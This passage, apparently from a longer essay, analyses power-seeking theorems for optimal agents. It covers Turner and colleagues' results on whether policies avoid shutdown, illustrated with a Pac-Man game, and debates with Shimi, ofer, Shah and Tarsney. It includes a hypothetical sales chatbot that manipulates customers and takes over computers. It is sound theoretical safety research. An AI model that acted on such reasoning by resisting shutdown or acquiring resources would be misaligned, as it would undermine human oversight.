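If one ending is split into many with different rewards, the best behaviour can change, and an encoding that merges those endings may hide the best one. Turner and his critics agree that a Pac-Man with enough different deaths would tend to run into the ghost. The calculation assumes that the deaths have unrelated rewards and that Pac-Man can choose among them immediately.

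### Policies as visit counts

Turner and colleagues describe a policy by how often it visits each state. Its visit distribution assigns to every state s′ the number

f(s′) = Σ γ^t P(the agent is in s′ at step t),

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A visit t steps in the future counts for γ^t, as a reward does. The value of the policy under a reward function R is therefore Σ f(s′)R(s′), summed over the states. For the game with four states and γ = 0.9, the visit distributions are:

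| Policy | *start* | *game over* | *cherry* | *apple* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk into the ghost | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the cherry | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Go on to the apple | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

With the earlier rewards of 0, 5, 0 and 10 for the four columns, this again gives values of 45 for the ghost and 81 for the apple. The rows depend only on the rules of the game, so we can compare the options on each side of a choice before picking a reward function.

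Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is the only optimal one for some reward function and discount rate. Distributions that fail this test don't count as extra options. For example, suppose Pac-Man could also walk back from the apple to the cherry. He could then alternate between them forever, but this would never be the only optimal choice, because staying at the better of the two would always be at least as good.

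For average reward, we multiply each visit distribution by 1 − γ and let γ approach 1. The limit is the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, which Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution. The four-state game has three of these, and in each the agent spends all its time in a single state. Splitting *game over* into m terminal states replaces one of the three distributions with m new ones, if Pac-Man can reach every new terminal state.

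### What "most reward functions" means

An action's optimality probability is the chance that it is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. If two actions tie, both count as optimal, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1.

An action's optimality probability depends on the distribution over reward functions. If the only possible reward function rewards *game over* and nothing else, walking into the ghost has an optimality probability of 1. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues compare all the shuffled versions of each reward function, as in the earlier example with the values 10, 5 and 0. They call this set the reward function's orbit. An action a is optimal over an action b for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour a as strictly favour b.

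The same definition applies to distributions. Shuffling a distribution changes which state gets which random reward, and the optimality probabilities of a and b are compared under each shuffled version. If the rewards are IID, shuffling changes nothing and the orbit has a single member, so a result about most distributions in the orbit holds for the IID distribution itself.

This definition gives every permutation the same weight. Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, which matters when the endings on one side resemble each other.

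### The theorem on endings

Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach from its present state, each outcome being a recurrent state distribution. The main theorem of Turner and colleagues has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′. That is, one can exchange some states in pairs so that every outcome in D′ turns into an outcome in D.
- The remaining non-dominated outcomes spend no time in any state that the outcomes in D or D′ use.

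Under these conditions, for most distributions over reward functions, average-reward optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in D as in D′. If D also has a non-dominated outcome outside the copy, the same statement with D and D′ swapped is false.

The proof idea is to take a reward function for which the best outcome lies in D′ and everything in D is worse, and swap the rewards of the paired states. The copy in D then gets the high value, and D′ gets the lower values that the copy had before. The other outcomes keep their values because they never visit the swapped states, so the best outcome now lies in D. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so within an orbit, each reward function that favours D′ has its own partner that favours D.

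This argument can fail when outcomes overlap. Suppose an agent can stay at x forever, stay at y forever, or alternate between y and a third state z, where it can't stay. The states x and y look interchangeable as places to stay, but across the six ways to assign the rewards 10, 6 and 0 to the three states, staying at x is best three times, staying at y twice and alternating once. Staying at y is best less often than staying at x because a high reward at y also raises the value of alternating between y and z.

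Random events cause a different problem. If ghosts move at random, a player who stays alive may be unable to guarantee any particular final position, so his policy leads to a spread of possible endings. Swapping states cannot turn a certain death into a spread of endings, so D may not contain a copy of D′. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the first condition hard to meet, and they leave for future work the case where sets of outcomes are only nearly similar.

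The theorem concerns where the agent ends up, not how it gets there. By itself, it shows that a robot tends not to stand forever in one particular spot in a room, though it may still pass through it. But an agent that enters a terminal state stays there, so an agent that tends to end up elsewhere must avoid entering that state at all.

For Pac-Man with one death, D′ contains that death and D contains all the other endings. Swapping the death with any other ending gives the required copy of D′ in D, so avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions. If the deaths outnumber the other endings, the set of deaths contains a copy of the set of other endings, and the theorem implies that optimal policies tend to end in death.

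In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner sketches a scaling law that strengthens the result when there are several copies. If D contains n non-overlapping copies of D′, then D is optimal over D′ for at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations of every reward function. This is because each permutation that strictly favours D′ has n partners that favour D, one for each copy. For example, suppose there are two deaths and 51 other endings. The 51 endings contain 25 non-overlapping copies of the pair of deaths, so survival is optimal for at least 25/26 of the permutations, or 96.15%. Turner conjectures that this bound can be replaced with the exact ratio 51/53, or 96.23%.

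He also notes that if every death is strictly worse than the best alternative for 99.99% of the permutations, then avoiding death is optimal for those same reward functions in any situation where that alternative remains available. In a note added to the post in 2023, Turner stands by its narrow technical claims but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because, he says, real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals.

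### One death against ten other endings

The case of separate terminal states needs only a symmetry argument. Suppose Pac-Man can reach ten other endings by staying alive, and death has m variants. He can steer to each of these m + 10 endings with certainty, and he maximises average reward. If the rewards are IID and ties have probability zero, each ending is equally likely to be the best, and death is optimal with probability

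m / (m + 10).

The probability that a death is the best ending is 9% with one death, 50% with ten, 99% with a thousand and 99.999% with a million. With 5 googolplex deaths, the probability that some other ending is best is 2 in a googolplex. If survival led to more endings, it would only take more deaths to reach the same probabilities. With 10,000 survival endings, a million deaths would still bring the probability up to 99%.

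The formula also holds without random rewards. If a reward function gives every state a different reward, and those rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the highest reward among the m + 10 endings falls on a death in exactly m/(m + 10) of the permutations. Turner's conjectured ratio is therefore correct for this simple kind of game.

The probability of death depends only on the ratio of deaths to other endings. If a sharper sensor split every ending into k variants, k of the 11k endings would be deaths, and the probability of death would still be 9%. Turner likewise notes that doubling the options on both sides doesn't change the result of the scaling law. A commenter replied that splitting only one branch does change the ratio, so the part of the world modelled in more detail would outweigh the rest. Turner agreed and called his remarks only the start of a theory.

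Average reward is also the setting that most favours survival here. When γ is close to 0, only the states one step away matter. If m death states and one survival state are each one step away, death is optimal with probability m/(m + 1). This probability is 50% with one death state and about 91% with ten.

The formula also assumes that no rewards are tied. Suppose a separate fair coin toss gives each ending a reward of 0 or 1. With a million deaths, at least one of them almost certainly has reward 1. But the probability that at least one of the ten other endings also has reward 1 is 1 − 2^(−10), or about 99.9%. Death and survival are then both optimal for nearly every reward function, and death alone is optimal in only about 0.1% of cases.

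### How much better the best death is

Optimality probability counts how often an option is best and ignores by how much. Turner and colleagues have a separate measure for the size of the advantage, which they call POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where the expectation is over reward functions. It leaves out the reward of the state itself, which the agent receives whatever it does, and the factor in front converts the discounted total into a reward per step.

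For IID rewards between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a POWER of ½. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of a state from which the agent can choose among n resting places approaches n/(n + 1), the expected maximum of n such rewards. Suppose Pac-Man can choose among m variants of death just after the collision. His POWER there is m/(m + 1), while in the other direction it is 10/11, or about 0.91. If m is a million, his POWER after the collision is about 0.999999.

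A Pac-Man who always avoided the ghost would be going the wrong way for 99.999% of reward functions, but he would lose only about 0.09 reward per step on average. The loss is small because the best of ten endings is already good, and adding a million more can't improve on it much if no reward exceeds 1.

An action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3. With IID rewards, the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

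### If the variants have similar rewards

In the m/(m + 10) calculation, the rewards of different endings are independent, so knowing that a million deaths have low rewards doesn't help predict the reward of the next. Suppose instead that similar endings have similar rewards. We draw a base reward for death and for each of the ten other outcomes, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each ending's reward is the base reward for its kind plus its own bonus between 0 and d.

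Let U be the base reward of death and M the highest base reward among the other ten outcomes. The reward for any death is at most U + d, and the best of the other endings has a reward of at least M. So death can be optimal only if U + d is at least M.

The probability that all ten base rewards are below x is x^10. The chance that death is optimal is therefore at most the average of (U + d)^10, counting any value above 1 as 1. If U is above 1 − d, which happens with probability d, the condition always holds. The other values of U contribute the integral of v^10 from d to 1. Adding the two parts gives

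d + (1 − d^11)/11.

This formula doesn't depend on the number of deaths. With d = 0.01, death is optimal with probability at most 10.1%, whether it has one variant or 5 googolplex. The limit is 19% for d = 0.1 and 59% for d = 0.5. For small d these limits are slightly too high, because the other endings have bonuses too. If all the bonuses are uniform between 0 and 0.01, the probability rises only to about 9.6% as the number of deaths grows.

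This is consistent with the theorem that most permutations of every reward function favour death when it has a million variants, because the model with base rewards belongs to the small minority of its orbit that favours survival. Suppose all the deaths have rewards between 0.30 and 0.31, and the cherry has the highest reward, 0.95. In 99.999% of the permutations of these rewards, one death gets the 0.95 and hardly any others get more than 0.31. The model never produces such a function if d = 0.01, since it keeps the deaths' rewards within 0.01 of each other.

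The ceiling exists because the bonuses have a maximum. If bonuses can be arbitrarily large, the best one keeps growing as the number of variants increases. For large m, the largest of m independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s is about s√(2 ln m). For an exponential distribution with mean s, where large values are more common, it is about s ln m.

| Distribution of the bonuses | Best of a million | Best of 5 googolplex |
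|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and d | just under d | just under d |
| Gaussian with standard deviation s | about 5s | about 2 × 10^50 s |
| Exponential with mean s | about 14s | about 2 × 10^100 s |

With Gaussian bonuses and s = 0.01, a million variants raise the probability that death is optimal from 9% to about 14%. Death would need about 10^2,170 variants for its best bonus to reach 1, the whole range of the base rewards. The 100,000-pixel screen described earlier can show far more pictures than that, 10^240,824. If each picture were a separate death with its own Gaussian bonus, the best bonus would be about 10.5, and death would almost always be optimal.

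That conclusion relies on a value 1,053 standard deviations above the mean. Nobody could check that the small differences in a real reward function follow a Gaussian distribution that far out. The calculation also gives each of the ten other outcomes only one variant. If every outcome had the same number of variants, the best bonuses would be nearly equal when that number was large, and the probability of death would return to about 1/11.

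### If chance selects the variant

Pac-Man gains from having many possible deaths only if he can choose the best one. If he walks into the ghost and random noise selects one of m deaths, each with probability 1/m, the m deaths amount to a single option, as with the random images of a room. The expected reward of that option is the average of the m rewards.

With IID rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, adding variants now makes death less likely to be optimal. Chance determines which death occurs, so the value of dying is the average reward of the variants, V. Adding variants tends to bring V closer to ½, while the best of the ten other endings is usually well above ½. For a given V, all ten are worse than death with probability V^10. Averaging V^10 over the possible values of V gives the probability that death is optimal, which is 1/11, or 9%, for one variant and 3% for two. With a million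 variants, V is almost exactly ½, and the probability is about (½)^10, or 0.1%.

The same effect can make survival less likely to be optimal. If death has a single variant and chance selects among 1,000 variants of each of the ten other endings, the average rewards of those ten endings all lie close to ½, and the highest is typically about 0.514. Death's single random reward exceeds that about 49% of the time, even though there are 10,000 other final states.

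Partial control lies between these extremes. Suppose Pac-Man can aim for any of a million deaths, but a fraction ε of his attempts produce a random one instead. The best death has a reward of almost 1 and a random one averages ½, so aiming for the best gives an expected reward of about 1 − ε/2. If he can reach the other endings reliably, death is optimal with probability about (1 − ε/2)^10. This is 60% when ε is 0.1, down from 99.999% with perfect control. When ε is 0.5, it is about 6%, lower than if there were only one death.

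### If Pac-Man has to steer towards a variant

Perfect control over a million variants takes many decisions. With four actions and no randomness, k decisions lead to at most 4^k different states. To be able to reach any of m deaths, Pac-Man therefore needs at least

log m / log 4

decisions. That is 10 for a million deaths and, as before, 1.7 × 10^100 for 5 googolplex. At 60 moves a second, the second number of moves would take about 9 × 10^90 years.

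A player with four possible moves can reach at most four different deaths on the next move. Even if ghosts blocked three of the four directions, each leading to a different death, and ten other endings remained within reach, death would be optimal with probability 3/13, or 23%. In a diagram that puts a million terminal states one step from the start, the player must have at least a million actions.

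Pac-Man could make the extra decisions before the collision. The final screen shows where everything was when he died, so he can produce a different death by first eating another pellet or drawing a ghost into another corner. To do this, he has to avoid the ghost that is next to him now. Splitting deaths by their final positions therefore increases the number of endings he can reach by staying alive for now. It gives him no reason to die at once unless most of those endings require an immediate collision.

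Alternatively, he could make the decisions after the collision. The state he enters when the ghost catches him is then not terminal, because he still has at least nine moves that determine how things end. *MDPs are not subjective* puts "die" in quotation marks where Turner grants that optimal policies would tend to do it immediately. An agent with so many choices after being caught would have lost the game only nominally. It would be moving towards the larger set of options, as optimal agents tend to do in the other examples.

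The delay also matters if the agent discounts later rewards. At γ = 0.99, rewards after the first 1,000 steps contribute at most 0.004% of the highest possible value. Four actions can lead to about 10^602 different endings within that time, which is still far more than ten, but the agent would lose almost nothing by ignoring the rest of the 5 googolplex. If the agent instead maximizes average reward, even a delay of 10^100 steps doesn't lower the average.

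These calculations assume that the agent already knows which death is best. Turner and colleagues describe an environment that shows how much this assumption can matter. The agent first goes left or right and has 10^(10^10) actions in each state. On the left, half the actions lead to one ending and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third ending, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. The right has three endings and the left has two, so going right gives more POWER. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so for that agent the right effectively has one ending and the left has two.

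Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the policies the agent would use instead of the optimal ones. When rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the objective is average reward, this version's value at the start is ½ for an agent that acts at random, ¾ for one that can choose among the three endings that are easy to find, and 5/6 for one that knows all five.

The same limit applies to the variants of Pac-Man's death. If their rewards are independent, he learns nothing about the others by trying one. Suppose he knows the rewards of the ten other endings and has tried k deaths. By symmetry, the probability that the best ending he knows of is a death is k/(k + 10), however many variants exist. This is 9% after one death and 50% after ten. If the rewards of the deaths instead lie within 0.01 of each other, then after trying one he knows that no other death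 can be better by more than 0.01.

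## Whether the number of states is a fact or a modelling choice

The chance that death is optimal for Pac-Man depends on how many endings each of his options can lead to. Turner holds that for a real agent this number is a checkable fact, while his critics reply that someone has to choose it. Turner, Adam Shimi and the commenter ofer had most of this argument in the comments under *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*.

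Turner argues that the agent's state and action encodings and the environment's dynamics fix the MDP, as long as what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees and does now. Given a distribution over reward functions as well, which actions tend to be optimal is a mathematical question. Anyone with access to the agent can inspect the encodings, so a claim that the ghost stands for 5 googolplex states can be proved wrong. Shimi thought that refuting such a claim would require finding optimal policies and watching whether they run into the ghost, which would be dangerous if the policies might seize power. Turner answered that nobody has to run the policies, because the dynamics and the two encodings already determine the number of endings.

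### Who chooses the interface

Shimi accepted that the interface largely fixes the MDP, but he thought the MDP was still subjective because engineers choose the interface. For instance, they could give Pac-Man just three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Going right would then lead to one outcome, just like going left, and would no longer count as seeking power.

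Shimi suggested that two aims limit the choice of state encoding. Engineers want good performance, which favours more states, and a simple model, which favours fewer. The first aim rules out his three-state Pac-Man, and the second rules out ofer's blog. He doubted that any single encoding balances the two perfectly, but he expected the same actions to seek power under any reasonable encoding.

Turner's condition on what the agent sees next excludes the three-state Pac-Man, because its labels leave out the ghosts and so would not behave as the states of an MDP. The condition allows a blog to be added to the state, since the next state still depends only on the current state and action. It therefore excludes many encodings that are too coarse, but none that are merely more detailed than necessary.

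Turner replied that he had never claimed there was one correct encoding. To predict what agents will do, he would take the environment as given, consider the encodings that engineers might supply, assign a distribution over reward functions to each, and apply the theorems. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% probability to an encoding with one death and two other endings, and 10% to an encoding with one death and one other ending. If rewards are IID and the agent maximizes average reward, the probability that death is optimal is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/2, or 35%.

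This reply answers Shimi if the question is about agents that someone will build. Which encodings are likely is then a matter of fact, even if forecasters disagree about it. The reply doesn't help someone who wants to know whether survival is instrumentally useful in Pac-Man with no agent specified. Turner also thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice of encoding would make little difference to the prediction in practice. The blog is a possible counterexample to that idea.

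### POWER and the blog that no one reads

ofer's objection concerns POWER, the average optimal value attainable from a state, normalised and without the state's own reward. Turner and colleagues base it on a philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with many goals. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average.

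POWER, like optimality probability, depends on the distribution over reward functions. ofer used IID rewards, in which case POWER depends only on the state graph and the distribution of a single state's reward. Adding the student's blog to the state turns the graph into an evenly branching tree, so ofer concluded that all states then have equal POWER.

In a finite tree this is true only of states at the same depth. Suppose there are two actions, rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises average reward. With n endings still within reach, POWER is n/(n + 1), as before:

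| Choices left | Endings within reach | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8/9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The objection still holds after the correction. Every action takes the agent one level down the tree, and the subtrees below all the states at that level have the same shape. So no action seeks more POWER than another, at any discount rate, and all actions are equally likely to be optimal. POWER would be equal at every state only if the tree were infinite, and Turner's theorems cover only finite MDPs.

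The blog also makes every action irreversible. Without the blog, an agent that can step into the next room and back loses very little by moving. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With the blog, the agent can return to the room but not to the earlier state, because the blog is now two entries longer.

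ofer had a second complaint about POWER, which doesn't involve the blog. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or leave for good to one of four terminal states. With uniform IID rewards and γ close to 1, its present state has a POWER of about 5/6 and each terminal state has ½. The action that seeks the most POWER is to stay, and an agent that always sought POWER would stay forever. But staying forever is optimal for only one reward function in five. Turner agreed that such cases exist and that a sentence in the version of the paper ofer had read was poorly worded. The revised paper puts more emphasis on the symmetries an environment must have before the theorems apply.

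### A game with a log

A two-move game shows the effect of recording actions. If Pac-Man first moves left, he dies. If he first moves right, he reaches a fork, where left leads to A and right leads to B. He stays wherever he ends up and maximises average reward. With IID rewards, death is optimal with probability 1/3.

If we add a log of both moves, it records the player's second push of the joystick even when Pac-Man dies on the first move. That push changes nothing in the maze, but each entry in the log now has its own reward. The endings are now *dead, left-left*, *dead, left-right*, A and B. Two of the four are deaths, so death is optimal with probability 1/2.

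The result is 1/3 again if the rewards don't depend on the log, so that both deaths always have the same reward, or if the log stops when Pac-Man dies, which leaves only one death.

| Game | Probability that death is optimal | POWER after left | POWER after right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Log of both moves | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Log of both moves, rewards ignore it | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
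| Log that stops at death | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

A longer log can raise or lower the probability that death is optimal. Suppose the game allows eleven joystick moves, of which only the first two affect the maze. If the log records all eleven, Pac-Man dies in 1,024 endings and survives in 1,024, and the probability stays at 1/2. If the log stops at death but continues while Pac-Man is alive, there is one ending with death and 1,024 without, and the probability is 0.1%. If the log continues only after death, there are 1,024 endings with death and two without, and the probability is 99.8%.

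Turner accepted that anyone can unroll a graph this way, and he explained the result by comparing the original game, M, with the unrolled game, M′. A reward function on M carries over to M′ as one that ignores the log. Under such functions, optimal policies behave as they did before, so they still tend to avoid shutdown. But rewards that are IID on M are not IID on M′. In the small game, rewards carried over from M always give the two deaths the same value, while independent continuous rewards on M′ would match with probability zero. "IID over states" is therefore a different assumption about the agent's goals in each game.

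Shuffling rewards instead of drawing them at random doesn't remove this dependence. In the small game with the full log, each side has two endings, so for every reward function, as many shuffled versions favour left as right. Turner made the same point about evenly branching trees in general.

Whether the agent needs to see the log also depends on the rewards. If the rewards don't depend on the log, hiding it doesn't reduce the reward the agent can earn. Suppose the log has three entries and only the ending *dead, left-left-right* gives any reward, which is 1 per step. After dying, Pac-Man must push left and then right. An agent that sees the label *dead* both times must use the same rule for both pushes. If it pushes left with probability p, it succeeds with probability p(1 − p), at most 1/4. An agent that could read the log could always succeed.

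Another commenter, who later deleted the comments, doubted that one state abstraction could work for every task, especially when the reward comes from something other than the agent's sensors. Turner asked for a concrete example and said he was not considering how designers express rewards in practice. The hidden log is a concrete example, but it falls outside Turner's argument, in which the agent sees the same states that receive rewards.

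### The chatbot

ofer granted that his argument doesn't apply where the agent can lose its influence over the environment, since the graph is then never an evenly branching tree. But he doubted that all real problems are of this kind. In his example, a chatbot acts as a salesperson, each conversation is one episode, and the state is all the text so far. If this includes messages that the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser, then nothing can cut the conversation short, and no message leads to more POWER than another.

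Turner agreed but did not see this as a problem. He thought the theory correctly implied that optimal policies in this environment have no particular tendencies. ofer objected that a capable enough chatbot might manipulate the customer, acquire resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that nothing is more capable than an optimal policy, and that an environment made only of text contains no resources to acquire. If people could shut the chatbot down for saying strange things, the tree would no longer branch evenly and POWER would vary from state to state.

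They had different environments in mind. Ofer meant a state that gives the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, where the chatbot's messages appear as if by magic. He took the blame for the confusion because he had first described the state as text. His reward was the money the customer pays. Suppose some message would hack the customer and set off a process that takes over most of the world's computers to increase the recorded payments. Then any optimal policy would send that message or one that earned at least as much.

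Turner called this statement vacuous because it is true of every possible message. It also concerned one reward function, whereas he took instrumental convergence to be a claim about most reward functions. If every sequence of messages leads to its own arrangement of atoms, this world has the same graph as a program that writes messages into a list. So if optimal agents tended to take over the world, they would also have to do the equivalent in the program, which Turner considered absurd.

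His comparison is correct for the set of all reward functions, because renaming the states turns this set into itself, but this does not establish whether it holds for a smaller set. For example, "Pay 1 for each dollar received" is a simple rule in the Earth-like world, but the same function looks like an arbitrary table of numbers when applied to the list of messages. ofer replied similarly that he had made no claim about most reward functions, and that a function drawn uniformly from all possible ones did not seem a relevant case.

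### Rewards for what the agent has done

Turner explained why tendencies disappear when the state contains a log by quoting a construction from Rohin Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. For any deterministic policy, the construction defines U(h, a) as 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and any departure from it earns 0. Every deterministic policy is therefore the best one for some reward function over histories.

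Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither seems to be pursuing a goal, yet both maximise expected utility for a suitable utility function. Shah uses them to argue that consistent preferences are not enough to make an agent goal-directed. Grace (2021) notes that others had made the underlying observation before Shah.

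*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* discusses a twitching robot whose utility function gives 1 to the actual consequences of its actual twitching and 0 to everything else. Ronny Fernandez stresses that this robot does not aim to twitch for as long as possible, and adds that Shah agrees a robot with that aim would be dangerous. Fernandez accepts the example but argues that if it is a good idea to model an agent as maximising expected utility, the agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model.

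The difference between the two robots matters when reward depends on the log. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each new log entry that reads "twitch". The robot has a reason to avoid destruction if the log stops when it is destroyed, but it loses no reward if the log keeps recording its choices afterwards.

When the state contains the full log, a reward for a history is a reward for a state, so Shah's construction applies to ordinary reward functions. Even a short log can make a behaviour uniquely optimal when it wasn't before. In the version of the game where Pac-Man can walk back and forth between the cherry and the apple, alternating was never the only optimal choice. If the state also records whether he has just moved, a reward of 1 for having just moved makes alternating the only optimal behaviour once he reaches the cherry.

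Turner challenged ofer to write a reward function on ordinary Pac-Man states that, with a discount rate close to 1, would make an optimal policy begin by circling the level counterclockwise. He said such functions provably exist but seem harder to specify. In the real game, this one is easier to specify than it sounds, because the missing pellets partly record Pac-Man's route. If the ghosts leave Pac-Man enough room, a designer could reward each screen by the length of the unbroken gap in the outer ring of pellets, measured counterclockwise from the starting point.

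Shah's construction also rules out state abstraction. With two actions and three moves, there are seven decision points, with one before the first move, two before the second and four before the third. There are therefore 2^7 = 128 deterministic policies, each uniquely optimal for some reward function on histories. By the earlier bound, an encoding that supports all of them needs seven labels, one for each decision point. The arrows in the tree with a million endings were the same construction on a larger scale.

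ofer was not persuaded that any of this explained the disappearance of instrumental convergence. It is easy to write reward functions without it in any environment, since a constant function will do. He also argued that a log that makes up a tiny fraction of the environment shouldn't affect the properties of "most objectives", even with a uniform prior over reward functions. If that means IID rewards for each state, the calculation goes against him. A log of a thousand left-or-right moves takes up only a thousand bits. In any deterministic game of that length where one of the two first moves is fatal, a complete log makes death optimal with probability 1/2, however large the rest of the world is.

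### Cameras and reversible physics

ofer asked why an action log should have a special status, when a security camera that films a robot does the same job. Turner replied that the log records the agent's choices even after the agent has been blown up, and called this supernatural. A destroyed robot can't affect what the camera films, so the usual reasons to avoid destruction still apply. The camera corresponds to the log that stops at death. If it keeps filming a robot that survives, it adds endings only on the side of survival, which makes death less likely to be optimal than it would be without a camera.

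ofer changed the example so that the agent never quite dies. The robot is shut in a small box, where it can still move but can't influence anything outside. If the state records its movements, the boxed robot has as many possible histories as a free one, and IID rewards treat them alike. Whether being boxed in is a loss for the robot then depends on whether its rewards concern the world outside.

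Turner answered that the size of the log didn't matter. In the unrolled game, the state splits cleanly into the action history and everything else, which isn't true of other parts of an environment. ofer replied that his argument doesn't need this split. It works if one can work out the complete action history from every state the agent can reach, which he thought plausible for complex environments that resemble the real world. He added that any deterministic environment with time-reversible dynamics meets this condition, except where several actions lead from one state to the same next state.

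This last claim requires a strong kind of reversibility, in which the present state determines the previous one whichever action the agent took. Being able to undo each action isn't enough. In a circular corridor, the agent can undo a step in either direction, but if it takes one step clockwise and one counterclockwise, it ends where it started, and you can't tell from its position which step came first.

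A finite encoding also can't hold a complete record of past moves for long. With four actions, there are 4^t histories of t moves. A screen with 100,000 pixels and 256 colours can show exactly 4^400,000 pictures. If each history needed its own picture, the pictures would run out at the 400,000th move, after less than two hours of play at 60 moves a second. From then on, the game would have to ignore further moves or let different histories end in the same picture.

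In Pac-Man, different histories lead to the same actual screen much sooner. The missing pellets show where he has been, but not always in what order, and the screen keeps no record of a walk up and down an empty corridor. So ofer's condition fails for Turner's example game, even if it holds for a description of every atom in a room.

### Where the exchange ended

By the end, Turner and ofer agreed on most of the mathematics, including that IID rewards on the unrolled graph favour no action and that POWER changes with the distribution over reward functions. Turner had shown that once the encodings, the dynamics and that distribution are fixed, the modeller has no further choices to make about optimal behaviour. On that basis, the number of game-over states in a given Pac-Man agent is a fact, so "5 googolplex" is a wrong answer.

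ofer had shown that a distribution can look neutral for one encoding and amount to a strong assumption for another. The small game with a log and rewards that ignore it has the same optimal play as the game without a log, yet IID rewards make death optimal with probability 1/2 in one and 1/3 in the other. Inspecting the agent reveals which set of states it has. It doesn't reveal whether rewards are independent across those states, and Turner's own forecasting procedure treats this as a separate step.

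They still disagreed about what instrumental convergence means in a world with a log. Turner held that it doesn't exist there for most reward functions over the new states, but he expected to see it in practice because people give agents highly structured goals rather than random preferences over action histories. ofer thought it made no sense for the thesis to fail because of a log that influences nothing. He preferred the philosopher Nick Bostrom's informal version, which refers to "a wide range of final goals", with each reward function weighted by the probability that someone will encounter an AI pursuing it.

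Both therefore needed a view about which reward functions are likely. ofer proposed giving more weight to simple ones, but Turner doubted that this would have the effect ofer wanted, since many simple reward functions also depend on the log. Turner then left the discussion, saying that he did not seem to be getting his points across.

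## Which reward functions agents are likely to have

Turner and Ofer each relied on a distribution over reward functions, and neither had a full defence of it. A forecaster can justify such a distribution in two ways. She can study how people build and train agents and estimate which goals those agents will have. Or she can admit that she knows nothing about the goals and look for a distribution that expresses her ignorance. Claims about "most reward functions" usually rely on the second approach.

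### Dividing up the outcomes

Under the principle of indifference, if you have no reason to favour any of n possibilities, you should give each a probability of 1/n. The classic objection is that n depends on how you list the possibilities. If you know only that a book's cover has a single colour, listing "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of 1/2, while listing "red", "blue" and "some other colour" gives it 1/3.

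IID rewards have the same problem. The probability that the agent's favourite outcome is a death equals the fraction of listed outcomes that are deaths, so a modeller who lists a second version of death raises that probability without learning anything about the agent.

No choice of distribution for the individual rewards avoids this. Suppose death has m equally likely variants with IID rewards, and the cherry has only one variant. The expected reward for death is then an average of m draws, so its variance is 1/m of the cherry's. Rewards therefore cannot be IID over both the detailed outcomes and the coarse ones, as the game with a log also showed.

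### What follows from ignorance alone

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to assume as little as possible. His agent moves through a finite decision tree to one of at least three final outcomes and maximises expected utility. Its utility function assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and comes from a distribution with three properties:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is.
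- Every region of utility functions with a non-zero volume has some probability.
- The probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero.

Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or uniformly distributed. He calls an agent with such a utility function a random agent.

At each point in the tree, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney measures power by comparing these sets. If position A offers every lottery that position B offers and some others, a random agent is more likely to choose A than B, because whatever is best in B is also available in A, and for some utility functions A has something better. If A's set extends beyond B's in every direction, the agent chooses A with probability 1.

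This supports survival as an instrumental goal without counting outcomes. Suppose that a dead agent leaves the world to a single lottery, and that a living agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing. The agent then loses no options by surviving. The result holds however finely one splits the outcomes, as long as a living agent can still reproduce whatever would have happened without it. Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. It fails in Pac-Man, because a living Pac-Man can't produce a game-over screen, and for an agent that cares whether it is alive.

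When neither of two sets of lotteries includes the other, Tarsney compares them after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. If set A contains a relabelled copy of set B, a random agent is at least as likely to choose A, but not necessarily more likely, even if A has extra lotteries. In his example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which is the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and an extra lottery, (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The agent still goes up half the time, because it does so whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2.

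Relabelling also makes the result depend on the list of outcomes again. If Pac-Man can choose from a million deaths and ten other endings, Tarsney's conditions favour death, as does Turner and colleagues' theorem. A distribution that gives all deaths similar utilities violates his first condition, because swapping the utilities of one death and the cherry would produce a function to which the distribution gives zero probability.

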